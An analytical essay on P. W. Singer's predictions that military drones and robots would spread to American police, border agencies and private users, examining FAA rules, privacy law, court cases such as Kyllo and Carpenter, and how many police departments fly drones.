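# P. W. Singer on Domestic Drones, Police Robots and the Spread of Military Robotics into American Life

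## Why did Singer expect military drones to reach the police and the border, and did they?

Peter Warren Singer (not the ethicist Peter Singer) is an American political scientist who writes about new technology in war. His book *Wired for War* (2009) described how the US armed forces took up drones, which are aircraft with no one aboard, and the remotely driven ground robots that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan sent ahead to deal with roadside bombs. From about 2010, when few American police departments had flown a drone, he argued that border agents and police in the United States would use the same technology, then businesses, and criminals too. He expected this to happen faster than lawmakers could write rules for it.

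According to *Full Site Text*, the plain-text version of his website, Singer has a doctorate in government from Harvard and worked for many years at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he was founding director of the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence. He is now a strategist at the think tank New America and a professor of practice at Arizona State University. He also runs Useful Fiction, a company that writes stories around real technology for military and other clients. He lists consulting work for the military, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, and an advisory role with the drone maker Skydio.

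DroneXL (2024) reported in June that Skydio, which sells drones to police, had formed a National Security Advisory Board with Singer on it, and Skydio's *National Security Advisory Board* page still listed him in August 2026. Valentine, writing for the company in *Skydio Announces New National Security Advisory Board with Leading Experts in Defense*, said the board would meet every quarter and help guide Skydio's defence strategy. He didn't mention police sales or pay for its members, but he did refer to a growing "defense and government business", which could include police. By December 2025 more than 1,000 public safety agencies were flying Skydio's aircraft, including the New York and San Francisco police, according to company figures in OODA Loop's *Skydio Reaches Deployment in More Than 1,000 Public Safety Agencies*. Skydio was founded in 2014, so the role can't have influenced what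 Singer wrote in 2010 or 2013, but it would bear on anything he has said about police drones since joining the board.

### The argument of 2013

Singer made his case most fully in March 2013, in Brookings' *The Predator Comes Home*, which begins with the wars after 9/11. When US forces first went into Afghanistan, they had a handful of drones in the air and no robots on the ground. By the time he wrote, they had more than 8,000 drones and 12,000 ground robots. GPS had let machines work out where they were, and the wars gave the armed forces a reason to buy them. So the military paid for the expensive work of finding out what the machines were good for.

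Drones then became easier to fly. Only a rated pilot could fly an early Predator, the large drone that the Air Force and the CIA used over Afghanistan and Pakistan, but by 2013 anyone with an iPhone app could fly some smaller models. As easier controls widen the pool of possible users and lower costs, other people start to copy uses that soldiers have already proved. Singer's main example is aerial surveillance, which he traced from the military to border security, then to the police, then to environmental monitoring. His second example is cargo. The military tested a robotic supply helicopter in Afghanistan, and logging companies were soon looking at the idea.

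Singer's police example was Mesa County, Colorado, where a small department found drones over 90% cheaper to operate than police helicopters. The county is a good example of military drone technology reaching the police, though mostly as know-how. According to Motorola Solutions, which sells police technology, former Air Force captain Chris Miser designed the county's Falcon drone after he left military drone work and founded a civilian company.

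The 90% figure needs some caution. A small drone that has to stay within sight of its pilot can do only part of a helicopter's job. More importantly, most departments that bought drones had no helicopter to replace. Gettinger (2018), in *Public Safety Drones*, found more than twice as many agencies with drones as with crewed aircraft. For departments without a helicopter, a drone adds a capability and an expense, with little or no saving. Singer's case allows for this, since he counted departments that "can't afford" aircraft among the future buyers, but the helicopter comparison is of little use to them.

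Drones were already in use at the border when Singer wrote about them. *We, Robot* (Singer, 2010) noted that the Department of Homeland Security was flying drones for border security and that Senator John Cornyn was complaining because Texas had not received any. Miami-Dade police had just got permission to fly theirs. It was still unclear how far and how fast drones would spread among ordinary police.

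### Horseless carriages and the computer of 1980

Singer used two historical comparisons to make different points. Many of the engineers he interviewed likened robots to the first cars. People called the car a "horseless carriage", naming it for what it lacked, much as they later said "unmanned aircraft", and nobody could yet foresee how it would change the world. *The Opportunities and Challenges of the Coming Domestic Drone Boom* (Singer, 2013) uses Virginia as an example. The first steam car appeared in Norfolk in 1899, and by 1915 the state had more than 37,000 cars. Yet as late as 1921, the Automobile Club of America advised motorists driving from New England to Florida to avoid Virginia because it lacked proper roads and reliable maps.

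Singer calls the wider consequences of an invention its "ripple effects". The car's direct effect was to replace stables with garages. Its ripple effects included suburbs, a warmer climate and sudden importance for desert nomads who lived above oil. Another was the modern FBI, which arose partly because bank robbers could drive across state lines. He thinks these indirect effects make a technology revolutionary and are much harder to deal with than the engineering. He also concluded that such a useful technology would not be banned, however much people worried about it, so the law would have to adapt.

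Bill Gates had offered the other comparison, likening robots to computers around 1980. Computers were then bulky and had few known uses, and the military was the main funder of research and a key customer. They later shrank and spread until people stopped noticing them; Singer said that his car had more than 100. The comparison suggests how robots could spread from the military to everyone else. It also suggests that once the civilian market is big enough, it will take the lead and manufacturers will stop adapting to the armed forces' needs, as had already happened with microchips.

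The car is a poor guide to whether military technology comes into domestic use, because cars did not start in the army. They show that law lags behind a popular machine. Both comparisons are also to technologies that spread widely, and plenty of military inventions have stayed military. Singer knew this, and he contrasted robotics with the atomic bomb and the aircraft carrier, which only great powers can build and use well. So the argument depends mainly on whether drones would become cheap, easy and legal enough for a sheriff's office to use.

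### The billion-times claim

The paper's estimate of how much computing power will grow is wrong by a wide margin. Singer defines Moore's law as a doubling of the computing power on a chip "just under every two years or so". If that continues for another 25 years, he writes, chips, computers and robots will be as much as a billion times more powerful.

Doubling every two years for 25 years gives $2^{12.5}$, or about 5,800. Doubling every 18 months, the faster rate people often quote, gives about 104,000. Reaching a billion in 25 years takes almost 30 doublings, or one every ten months. Singer says the law had held for the previous 40 years. At his rate of one doubling every two years, that gives $2^{20}$, or roughly a million, so he was expecting the next 25 years to bring a thousand times more growth than the last 40.

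Singer makes a separate mistake in the next sentence, where he asks what would happen if technology moved "just 1/1000th slower" and answers that the gain would be only a million. He divided the result by a thousand instead of slowing the pace by a thousandth, which would have turned his billion into about 980 million. Even a gain of a million requires a doubling every 15 months, which is faster than Moore's law as he defines it. The same figures appear in an earlier version of the argument, Brookings' *The Robotics Revolution* (2012), so the mistake was not confined to one draft.

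The error in Singer's arithmetic weakens what he says about the robots of the 2030s. He warned that the military would soon have tens of thousands of machines "with far different capabilities", and anyone who used his arithmetic to judge how different would overestimate the growth in computing power by a factor of at least 10,000 or so. The error has very little effect on his argument about police, because a sheriff needs a drone that carries a decent camera and that a deputy can learn to fly, and ordinary progress in electronics was enough for that.

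### What the 2012 law opened, and when

In 2013 the remaining barrier was legal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides who may fly what in American airspace, and police departments and universities then needed special permits to fly drones. Singer put the number of permits issued so far at 1,428. Congress had told the FAA to open the national airspace to drones by September 2015, though Singer doubted it would meet the deadline. Once the airspace opened, he wrote, a maker of small surveillance drones whose only real client was the US military would gain as many as 21,000 more clients, counting every state and local police agency. He expected a boom like the one the Internet brought to desktop computing.

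In U.S. Congress' *H. R. 658*, the date of 30 September 2015 applies to "civil" drones, those of businesses and private operators. Police drones are "public" aircraft, for which Congress created a separate, faster track. The FAA had to decide on their applications within 60 business days. The act also required agreements, within 90 days, that would let public safety agencies fly drones of 4.4 pounds or less in daylight, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and more than five miles from any airport. So the police did not have to wait for the deadline to which Singer tied their entry into the market. I would call this a small error in his account, except that the civil side also mattered a great deal to police, because it produced the drones that most of them bought.

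The September 2015 date passed without a general rule. On 21 June 2016, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT and FAA Finalize Rules for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) announced the first standing rules for routine commercial flights. They covered drones under 55 pounds, and the main restriction, according to the FAA's *Summary of Small Unmanned Aircraft Rule (Part 107)* (2016), was that the pilot or an observer had to keep the aircraft in sight. Police could choose to fly under the same rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *Summary of Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Final Rules* (2016). Gettinger estimated that the number of public safety agencies with drones grew by about 82% in the year to May 2018. Singer had said such growth would follow once the airspace opened, but consumer drones were also getting cheaper and better in those years,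 and it is hard to separate the two causes.

Flight beyond visual line of sight, or farther than the drone's operator can see, has taken much longer. The FAA proposed a general rule in August 2025, nearly a year late. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review, four days before its legal deadline. One contested provision would make some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones. More than eleven years after Singer's date, the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes full integration as something the agency is working toward.

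Police have not had to wait for that rule either. They fly under waivers, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) describes as part of a patchwork, and in April 2025 the FAA made the waivers much easier to get. Under one change, a department can now get approval without posting an observer on a roof to watch the sky, which saves a good deal of labour (Dronelife, 2025).

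### How many police fly drones

The easier waivers matter most for "drone as first responder" programmes. The drone sits in a dock, often on a municipal roof, until an operator at a desk sends it to an emergency call, where it often arrives before the officers. Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018. The FAA granted 976 waivers for these programmes from then until April 2025, and more than that in the following ten months, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained the list of recipients. By February 2026 over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had a waiver, though some of them have not started flying.

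Counts of agencies with drones of any kind go back further. Gettinger found at least 910 state and local public safety agencies with drones in 2018. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (2020) found at least 1,578, about 70% of them in law enforcement, or roughly 1,100 police agencies. Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) put the number of police and sheriff's departments with drones at 1,500 by late 2024.

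That last figure is about 7% of Singer's 21,000. He offered 21,000 as a ceiling, so this does not refute him, but a reader of the 2013 paper would probably have expected more after a decade. MTAS (2026), a University of Tennessee service that advises local governments, lists limited funding, too few staff, too little training, and running costs among the obstacles. Singer was right that the aircraft would become cheap, but his argument largely leaves out the cost of the people who fly them, which has stayed high.

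The departments that do have drones can use them heavily. AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* lists 294,652 flights, averaging about 16 minutes, from records that 182 agencies had chosen to publish by September 2026. The national total must be higher. Skydio says that its software has received over 25 million calls for service, but those are places where an operator might send a drone, and most of them need not have led to a flight. Many flights have little to do with anything the military proved. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's programme which found that drones often went to low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

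### Where the Predator itself went

Within the United States, the Predator of Singer's title has been used mainly by the federal government. Customs and Border Protection flies an unarmed version of the MQ-9, the Predator's larger successor, and has used it well away from the border. It flew one over Minneapolis during the protests of May 2020, and in June 2025 it confirmed that its MQ-9s were flying over Los Angeles to support federal agents during protests against immigration raids. Local police bought other kinds of drones. The Center for the Study of the Drone found that most public safety drones in 2020 were consumer models or slightly better "prosumer" ones.

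This fits the second half of Singer's computer comparison better than the first. The military proved that watching from the air was useful, but a civilian industry built the drones that made it affordable. Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025) make a related point about China in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, arguing that its large civilian drone industry would let it deploy drones on an unprecedented scale in a war over Taiwan. Singer seems to have stopped writing about American police and border drones. The index of articles on his website, which runs to June 2026, has no title on either subject from 2024 onward, though he may have discussed them in interviews.

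### Market or state?

Ian Shaw, a geographer at the University of Glasgow, explains the same spread differently in *Predator Empire* (2016). He traces how American military strategy, state surveillance and domestic policing grew together from the Vietnam War onward. He argues that the United States is moving from an empire that depends on soldiers to one that depends on machines, and that drones over American cities and drones over Pakistan are part of the same long project of watching and enclosing people. Shaw treats prices and customers, Singer's main explanation, as secondary.

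Among local police, the kind of drone in use supports Singer's account. Many departments fly hobbyists' quadcopters, which one would not expect if the state were simply extending its military apparatus. The funding fits his account less well. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power, describes a drone seller that devoted a page of its website to helping police apply for federal emergency-management grants. The Appeal, a criminal-justice news site, reports that wealthy donors and police foundations pay for surveillance equipment in many cities. Purchases made with other people's money are weak evidence that drones are worth their price. Singer also acknowledged that politics affected the market. He reported that the industry's trade group had spent a quarter of a million dollars lobbying for the 2012 law and had told donors that its suggestions often went into the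 text word for word.

The evidence is mixed for Shaw's stronger claim, that the separate pieces join into one system. EFF says the surveillance company Flock Safety has turned its drones into flying licence-plate readers, and Skydio's software takes in feeds from 911 systems, body cameras and real-time crime centres. But MTAS found that the integration of drones with other police technology "remains very limited". The combined system is available as a product, and some large departments may well be close to having it, but many ordinary departments have a drone, a camera and too few trained pilots.

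On balance, Singer's account fits the local police better, if we add federal grants and a cooperative regulator to the market he describes. It does not fit the flights over Minneapolis and Los Angeles, where a federal agency used a military aircraft it already owned for border work. Those flights involved no falling prices or new customers, and they are much closer to what Shaw describes.

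## What rules did Singer think domestic drones needed?

Singer thought a ban on drones was out of the question, so he wanted laws to govern them, and he expected those laws to develop as traffic laws had. In 1903 William Eno published *Rules of the Road*, which proposed one-way streets and passing only on the left. Nobody had to obey Eno, so governments eventually wrote traffic laws. Singer expected drones to have voluntary codes first too, and he wanted Congress and the states to follow with enforceable rules, though he said much less about what those rules should be.

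### Is a drone different from a police helicopter?

In his March 2013 paper for Brookings, Singer gave several reasons for thinking that drones raised new privacy problems. He was responding to people who argued that planes and street cameras had already raised the same ones.

Singer began with recording. He argued that a robot has to sense its surroundings to work, so it is always storing information about whatever it passes, while the crew of a plane must decide to record. A drone looking for one person would therefore gather data on a whole city along the way. This argument confuses sensing with storing. A drone can find its position by GPS without keeping any video, and police can leave the recorder off. Police policy in Eugene, Oregon, allows officers to record only when they expect the footage to be useful as evidence or to make police work more transparent. Crewed aircraft also carry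 recording equipment. A 2013 federal privacy assessment, reprinted in the National Institute of Justice's *Considerations and Recommendations for Implementing an Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program*, lists video and radar on the border agency's helicopters and planes as well as its drones. Fixed street cameras are usually installed specifically to record everyone who passes.

Singer also pointed out that drones can loiter, some of them for days. Large military models can, but most police drones make only short flights. A helicopter can stay up much longer, and a camera on a pole can stay in place permanently. When Baltimore's police wanted to watch most of their city all day, they hired crewed planes.

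As an example of electronic snooping, Singer cited a drone shown at the 2011 DefCon hacking conference that could break into Wi-Fi networks and intercept calls and text messages. It would pick up bystanders' messages as well as a suspect's. But the threat comes from the interception equipment, which a plane or a parked van could also carry.

Singer's argument was stronger on size and mobility. A small drone can come close to a window and then follow someone down the street. A helicopter is too big and loud to do this unnoticed, and a fixed camera cannot follow anyone. In 1989, dissenting in a case about a police helicopter, Justice William Brennan imagined an aircraft that could hover over a courtyard without noise, wind or dust while the police found out what people were reading and who had come to dinner. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted him in a paper from about 2016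 and thought police by then had something close to it.

Oddly, Singer left cost off this list, though he emphasized it elsewhere. The expense of a helicopter limits how often police can look into people's gardens. A drone removes much of that limit, even with the operator's pay included. If police fly ten times as often, they will see far more of people's private lives, even if each flight reveals no more than a helicopter flight would. I think this is a better argument than the one about constant recording.

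### Whose job was privacy?

Singer thought Congress had given the FAA only part of the problem to solve when it told the agency to open the airspace to drones. In an ABC News interview excerpted in Brookings' *Rise of the Machines*, he said the FAA was thinking about how to stop small drones from hitting other aircraft, but not about privacy, what police should be allowed to do, or how to keep drones away from criminals.

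The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and more than 100 organizations, experts and members of the public had already petitioned the FAA in February 2012 for a public rulemaking on drones and privacy, according to EPIC's *Industry Association Publishes Guidelines for Drone Operators* (2012). John Villasenor of UCLA and Benjamin Wittes of Brookings opposed this in a Washington Post op-ed that April (Brookings, *Regulating Domestic Drones on a Deadline*). They argued that the FAA had a hard safety job, tight deadlines and no expertise in privacy, a field where people dispute nearly every principle. They added that phones and networked computers raised many of the same concerns, but an aviation agency's rules would cover only drones.

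This does not really contradict Singer, who complained that nobody was dealing with privacy but did not ask the FAA to take it on. Villasenor and Wittes explained why the FAA should not, but did not settle who should. The Congressional Research Service's *Integration of Drones into Domestic Airspace* (2013) noted that Congress could set the policy itself or leave it to federal agencies. For privately flown drones, Wells Bennett argued in Brookings' *Civilian Drones, Privacy, and the Federal-State Balance* that the states should take the lead, with some help from the FAA.

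In a February 2015 memorandum, President Obama took an approach closer to what Villasenor and Wittes wanted. He told federal agencies to adopt privacy policies for their own drones and asked the Commerce Department to bring companies and other interested groups together to agree on best practices for private ones. He told the department not to focus on police use. Local police departments that bought drones with federal grants had to have a privacy policy, but there was still no national rule about what police could film.

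### The industry's code and Robert Morris's reply

In July 2012 the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the trade group that had lobbied for the 2012 law, published its *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations Industry "Code of Conduct"* (2012). Companies and users who adopted it promised to fly safely, obey the law, use trained pilots and "respect the privacy of individuals". The code is under three pages long and contains no penalties.

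Singer and Jeffrey Lin criticized AUVSI's code that month in an Atlantic article, Brookings' *Baby Steps*. They welcomed the code as a start, but noted that a drone maker who broke it risked less than a golfer who broke a country club's rules. The promise to obey the law added nothing, since members already had to. "Respect" for privacy might mean getting people's permission before filming them, or good public relations. AUVSI also didn't explain who would decide whether a pilot was competent.

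They also found gaps. The code covered lost radio links and bad weather, but not hacking, although a Texas university team had recently hacked a drone's navigation system. It also did not settle who would be liable for an accident. Singer returned to liability in 2013, writing that software errors do not fit neatly under the causes that aviation law and insurance recognize, which are a broken part, a pilot's mistake or an act of God. Fault is also hard to assign because many people may write, sell and maintain a program over many years. His example was a parked Predator in Djibouti whose engine started in March 2011 with the ignition off and the fuel lines closed. Technicians blamed a software bug but never found it.

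Robert Morris, a former Army drone platoon leader and president of AUVSI's Pittsburgh chapter, replied on the robotics site Hizook. He accused Singer and Lin of attacking a straw man, because AUVSI had never offered its code as a substitute for regulation. He wrote that the industry was "dying to be regulated", since the alternative for most commercial users was a ban. He also complained that the article offered no path forward. He wanted privacy rules to cover what people do with information, whatever device collects it, and he objected to spying by a plainclothes officer as well as by drone.

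The straw-man charge is only partly fair. Singer and Lin did not accuse AUVSI of wanting to replace the law, and they agreed with Morris that the law had to change. His reply also doesn't refute their complaint about penalties, because a trade group can expel a member without waiting for Congress.

Morris was right that the article lacked a path forward. It ends by calling for "actual policy and real laws", and when Singer reused much of it in his paper eight months later, he still did not say when police should need a warrant or how long they could keep footage. He could have adopted or disputed the proposals in a 2011 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) report by Jay Stanley and Catherine Crump, which he quoted. As Stanley (2012) summarized the report in *Police Chiefs Issue Recommendations on Drones*, the ACLU wanted police to fly drones only with a warrant, in an emergency, or with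 specific grounds to expect evidence of a particular crime. It also wanted independent audits and limits on keeping images.

Morris was also mostly right that rules should ignore the type of device. Three of Singer's four privacy concerns apply to crewed aircraft or street cameras too, and a law about drones alone would not have covered Baltimore's planes. But Morris set police aside as a special case that already had a fair amount of regulation, when in fact very little regulation covered police surveillance from the air.

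### What the police chiefs promised

In August 2012 the International Association of Chiefs of Police issued its own guidelines, and Singer was harder on these. He reported that police would not let the public inspect drone images and would not store them unless they were evidence of a potential crime or part of an investigation, an exception he called "a pretty large out clause". He also ridiculed a plan to telephone residents before flights, or to warn them from a patrol car's loudspeaker.

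Singer reported the rule on public inspection backwards. Under the guidelines, images that police keep "should be open for public inspection" unless the law exempts them. His own source, The Washington Times (2012), reported this correctly in its first sentence. He was right that the exception for keeping images was broad, but it was even broader than he reported because police could also keep footage for training.

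The chiefs asked departments only to "consider" an automated system for telephoning residents, partly so that people could get out of the way of a falling drone. Stanley praised the idea as a strong step towards public notice. Singer's practical objection has held up better, because a department that flies several times a day can hardly call the whole neighbourhood each time. Many departments now publish their flights afterwards, which is easier but too late for anyone who wants to close their curtains.

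Stanley found a more serious weakness in the warrant rule. The chiefs promised to get a warrant before a flight that would intrude on a "reasonable" expectation of privacy. The Constitution already required that, and the dispute was over which expectations are reasonable.

### Kyllo, Jones and the backyard

That dispute is for the courts to decide. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires searches to be reasonable, which usually means police need a warrant. Singer doubted that existing cases settled much about drones, and he discussed two of them.

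In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a federal agent without a warrant pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and found signs that someone was growing marijuana inside. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's test, the government conducts a search when it uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in.

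Singer noticed that the condition about public use in *Kyllo* could undo the limits many people expected the ruling to place on police drones. As more people buy drones and the cameras they carry, it gets harder for a homeowner to argue that the police used something unusual. Anyone can now buy a drone with a thermal camera. So the ruling may protect people less as the technology spreads, even if no judge changes the rule.

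Singer's warning is sound, but it has limits. Scalia described one situation in which police have carried out a search, and that does not mean they may point any common device at a house. A court could still apply the older test from *Katz v. United States* (1967) and ask whether the resident had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Two other cases matter more for gardens and yards. Singer's paper leaves them out, although Villasenor and Wittes had discussed both a year earlier. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to fly over a yard with a ten-foot fence at 1,000 feet and look for marijuana. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it ruled the same way on a search from a helicopter at 400 feet. Small police drones generally fly lower than 400 feet, and the Court has not decided whether that makes a difference.

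Singer misdescribed *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks with a GPS device. He wrote that the Supreme Court required a warrant, but the Court held that attaching the device and using it to follow the car was a search, without deciding whether a warrant was always necessary. He also attributed to the Court the view that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The Cato Institute explains that this was the trial court's reasoning.

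The second mistake matters because Singer then suggested that police might be free to track a car as long as they attached nothing to it. Scalia's majority opinion did rest on the physical intrusion. But Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the nine justices, thought that four weeks of tracking invaded privacy in itself, and a fifth, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, was sympathetic to that view.

The Court went further in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's past location records from a phone company, even though police can get those records without attaching a tracking device. The majority said its ruling did not call into question ordinary tools such as security cameras.

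In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance in Baltimore. Police there had hired a company that photographed about 90% of the city from planes for roughly twelve hours a day, weather permitting, and kept the images for 45 days. The court ruled 8–7 that using this record to trace people's movements was a search that required a warrant. A drone programme that did the same would face the same requirement.

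State courts have begun to consider shorter flights. Life Safety Alliance's *A Response to the Concerns of Civil Liberties Groups* (2025) describes a Michigan case in which a township used a drone to photograph junk cars on Todd Maxon's land. An appeals court held that the township needed a warrant, but in 2024 the state's supreme court decided the case on other grounds and left the question open. The same year, Alaska's supreme court required police to get a warrant before using a zoom lens from the air to look into the area around a home that people cannot see from the ground. That case involved a crewed plane. The ruling was based on Alaska's constitution, so it does not bind other states.

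The courts have given people more protection from long-term tracking than Singer expected, but he was right to think the law was unclear about a single short flight over a backyard.

### Exponential technology, glacial law

In TED's *Drones, war, science fiction, cybercrime* (November 2013), Singer said the gap between technology and government keeps growing because technology moves at an exponential pace and government at a glacial one. He made the same point about laws in an interview with The World (2017). One of his examples was that eight of the nine Supreme Court justices reportedly did not use email.

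The slow pace of the courts gives him some support. Police tracked Jones in 2005, but the Supreme Court didn't rule on the case until 2012. By then, as Singer pointed out, police no longer needed a physical tracker. Congress has been even slower. In July 2023, its research service found "no specific legislative framework" for federal police use of drones.

His description fits the states much less well. Most police departments still had no drone in about 2016, but by then twelve states had laws requiring warrants for police drones, according to the Cato Institute. Some states later relaxed their rules to allow uses that police wanted. In 2021 Florida allowed police to fly drones over crowds of 50 or more, and in 2023 Illinois allowed flights over public events. Someone who worries about surveillance might dislike the result, but legislators in both states had acted early, so slowness did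 not cause it.

### How it feels to be watched

Singer also thought that people's reactions to drones would depend on who was flying them. American soldiers in Afghanistan said they slept better with a drone overhead, while many Afghan civilians found the same aircraft intrusive and frightening. In the United States, a drone might deter a mugger or seem like Big Brother. He particularly feared that drones would come to symbolize police who watch "people they don't know, on the cheap, from afar".

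The Afghan comparison is loose, since some of the drones over Afghanistan carried missiles. But some police do want the public to feel watched. In 2014 Richard Biehl, the police chief of Dayton, Ohio, said of a surveillance plane that he wanted people "to be worried that we're watching". The ACLU argues that such worry makes people censor themselves. Life Safety Alliance answers that the research is thin and that in at least one study security cameras made people behave more helpfully.

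In 2022, police in Elizabeth, New Jersey, sent a drone first to about 1,400 calls and cleared 21% of them remotely, which freed officers for other work. For a noise complaint, many residents may prefer a drone to an armed officer at the door. But handling calls from a screen gives police fewer chances to get to know the people they are watching, which was Singer's concern.

### The rules police work under now

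As of April 2025, the limits on police drones depended mostly on where they were flying. Minnesota lists nine situations in which police may fly without a warrant, including emergencies and crash investigations. Police there need a warrant to use facial recognition or collect data on protests, and they must report every warrantless flight and the cost of the programme. Illinois bans facial recognition and, according to Life Safety Alliance, requires police to destroy drone data within 30 days. Maine requires procedures for destroying unnecessary recordings. Cities can set stricter rules than their states. Anchorage, for example, bans routine drone patrols.

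Federal agencies mostly follow their own policies. The Justice Department's 2015 guidance set a 180-day limit on keeping personal information, with exceptions for authorized purposes. Customs and Border Protection's 2013 policy was to record over irrelevant footage about every 30 days. Neither document gives the public a right to sue.

Many local departments also rely on policies they wrote themselves. Nearly 90% of 123 agencies with drones had a written policy, according to a 2020 Justice Department report. An organization can ignore its own promises, which is the same weakness Singer saw in AUVSI's code. New York's police had pledged not to fly over private property without a warrant, but Mayor Eric Adams then announced that drones would check on backyard parties over Labor Day weekend.

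Life Safety Alliance, which wrote its report with a Rutgers policing centre and a group of police trainers, considers most of the fears speculative. A 2014 Brookings paper called it premature to conclude that widespread privacy violations were imminent, and eleven years later the Alliance still saw none. This finding deserves some weight, because police had made a great many drone flights by then. But people rarely know what a drone has filmed, and some of the Alliance's reassurance comes from police spokesmen. A count of drone abuses would also leave out Baltimore, where police secretly tested surveillance planes for months before reporters found out in 2016.

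## Who else did Singer expect to use drones?

Singer expected almost anyone who wanted a drone to get one, including terrorists, burglars, reporters and protesters. He called the military side of this "open source" warfare, after software that anyone may copy and change. He was already making the argument in *Prepare for the Robot Wars* (Singer, 2009), an interview about his book. He said there that a thousand dollars was enough to build a drone about as capable as the Ravens that American soldiers had flown in Iraq a few years earlier.

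### Reach without an air force

Singer's argument starts with cost. Unlike an aircraft carrier or an atomic bomb, a drone uses mostly off-the-shelf technology, and hobbyists can build and fly their own. Non-state actors, meaning people outside any government, can therefore do things that used to take an air force. Singer pointed out that the Luftwaffe could not cross the Atlantic to attack North America in the Second World War, but a blind 77-year-old man had since built a drone that flew itself across.

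In his 2013 Brookings paper, Singer added that attackers who use drones no longer have to be willing to die. He thought this would bring in new attackers and make the successors of al-Qaeda, the Unabomber and Timothy McVeigh "far more lethal".

The Atlantic flight shows that a hobbyist can fly a drone that far, but Singer doesn't say that it carried anything, and the Luftwaffe would have had to carry bombs. His point about dying fits the 9/11 hijackers but not the other two men he named, since the Unabomber mailed his bombs and McVeigh left his in a parked truck. A drone might have given those two more targets, but they could already attack without dying.

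### What his cases show

Singer's cases include plots, spying and actual warfare, and he tended to run them together.

The main plot Singer described was that of Rezwan Ferdaus, whom the FBI arrested in 2011. Ferdaus wanted to repeat 9/11 by flying a large drone into the Pentagon. He obtained the drone, then asked an FBI informant where he could get explosives. Singer concluded that the drone was now easier to get than the bomb. That is a fair reading, but the drone alone was not enough for the plan, and Ferdaus was caught looking for explosives. Singer also mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had explored a drone attack on a G-8 summit, though the plan apparently went no further.

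Two of Singer's cases involve unarmed drones used to watch people. Thieves in Taiwan used tiny helicopters with pinhole cameras as lookouts and stole $4 million worth of jewellery before police caught them. In Arizona, civilian "border militias" copied the Border Patrol by flying drones on their own patrols, which Singer called arguably illegal.

The military cases come from abroad. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, flew at least four drones in its war with Israel. But Hezbollah has thousands of fighters and Iran's backing, so it is a weak example of what a few people can do with parts from a shop. ISIS is closer to what Singer had in mind. In 2017 he told The World that it had carried out 60 drone operations around the battle of Mosul in December 2016 and January 2017, and he called this "a little miniature air force". His figure doesn't separate scouting flights from attacks, so it doesn't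 show how much harm the drones did.

No one carried out an attack in any of Singer's American cases, and he warned readers not to think only about terrorism. Terrorists put bombs in cars, he wrote, but criminals mostly used early cars to get away. That comparison turned out to be a good guide to how criminals would use drones.

### Reporters, protesters and a father at the bus stop

Singer also gave many harmless examples. In a July 2012 radio interview, Brookings' *Drones Provide an Eye in the Sky, but Who's Watching Them?*, he described Polish protesters who flew a drone over riot police to put any police crimes online. Small news outlets in the Midwest had used drones to cover flooding, and by 2013 two American universities were teaching drone journalism. One father had a drone follow his child to the school bus stop, and Singer thought the child might one day discuss this with a therapist.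 An Australian team had built a drone to look for lost hikers.

The Polish case matters most for his argument because the protesters used a drone to watch the state. Singer also cited a similar American case but didn't recognize it as one. He wrote that hunters in Pennsylvania had shot down a drone doing "environmental monitoring", but according to the headline of the article he cited, an activist group was using it to film a pigeon shoot.

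### Can the law decide who gets a drone?

In Slate in 2010, Singer called for the armed forces and homeland-security agencies to plan and train for a wider range of threats, including drones used by other people. The 9/11 Commission had blamed the 2001 attacks partly on a "failure of imagination", and Singer feared another such failure. He also wanted new law on "who should have access to such dangerous technologies", but didn't say whom it should exclude or whether it should cover toys.

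Travis Deyle, the founder of Hizook, thought such rules would do little good. In a comment under Robert Morris's 2012 reply to Singer, he wrote that any basic engineer could build a capable drone, so worries about terrorism were "to a degree" moot. He argued that heavy regulation would only hurt legitimate users, as he believed it had in home chemistry and rocketry. Deyle was answering Singer's later Atlantic article, but his objection applies even better to the Slate proposal. It also follows from Singer's own premise, because a law on access can achieve less the easier drones are to get.

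Deyle's argument applies best to a determined engineer. Many people who misuse drones are not engineers and buy the drones they use, so rules on sales or registration could still affect them. His objection also does not apply to Singer's other proposal, planning for an attack, which makes sense whether or not anyone can prevent the purchase.

### Prisons, stadiums and the lights over New Jersey

Criminals in the United States now use drones routinely, so far mostly for surveillance and deliveries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (July 2026), criminal networks fly drugs, weapons and phones to prisoners, and the federal prison agency says these flights are increasing. Smuggling organizations at the border use drones to watch and avoid officers. The paper describes an attack on a crowd only as a potential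 use.

Police are worried about more harmful uses. In September 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank on policing, published a report on malicious drones. Its director, Chuck Wexler, warned against another "failure of imagination", the phrase Singer had borrowed 16 years earlier. According to the report, as recounted in SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), New York police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month. But the city bans most take-offs and landings, so that number must include many flights by people who only wanted to film the skyline.

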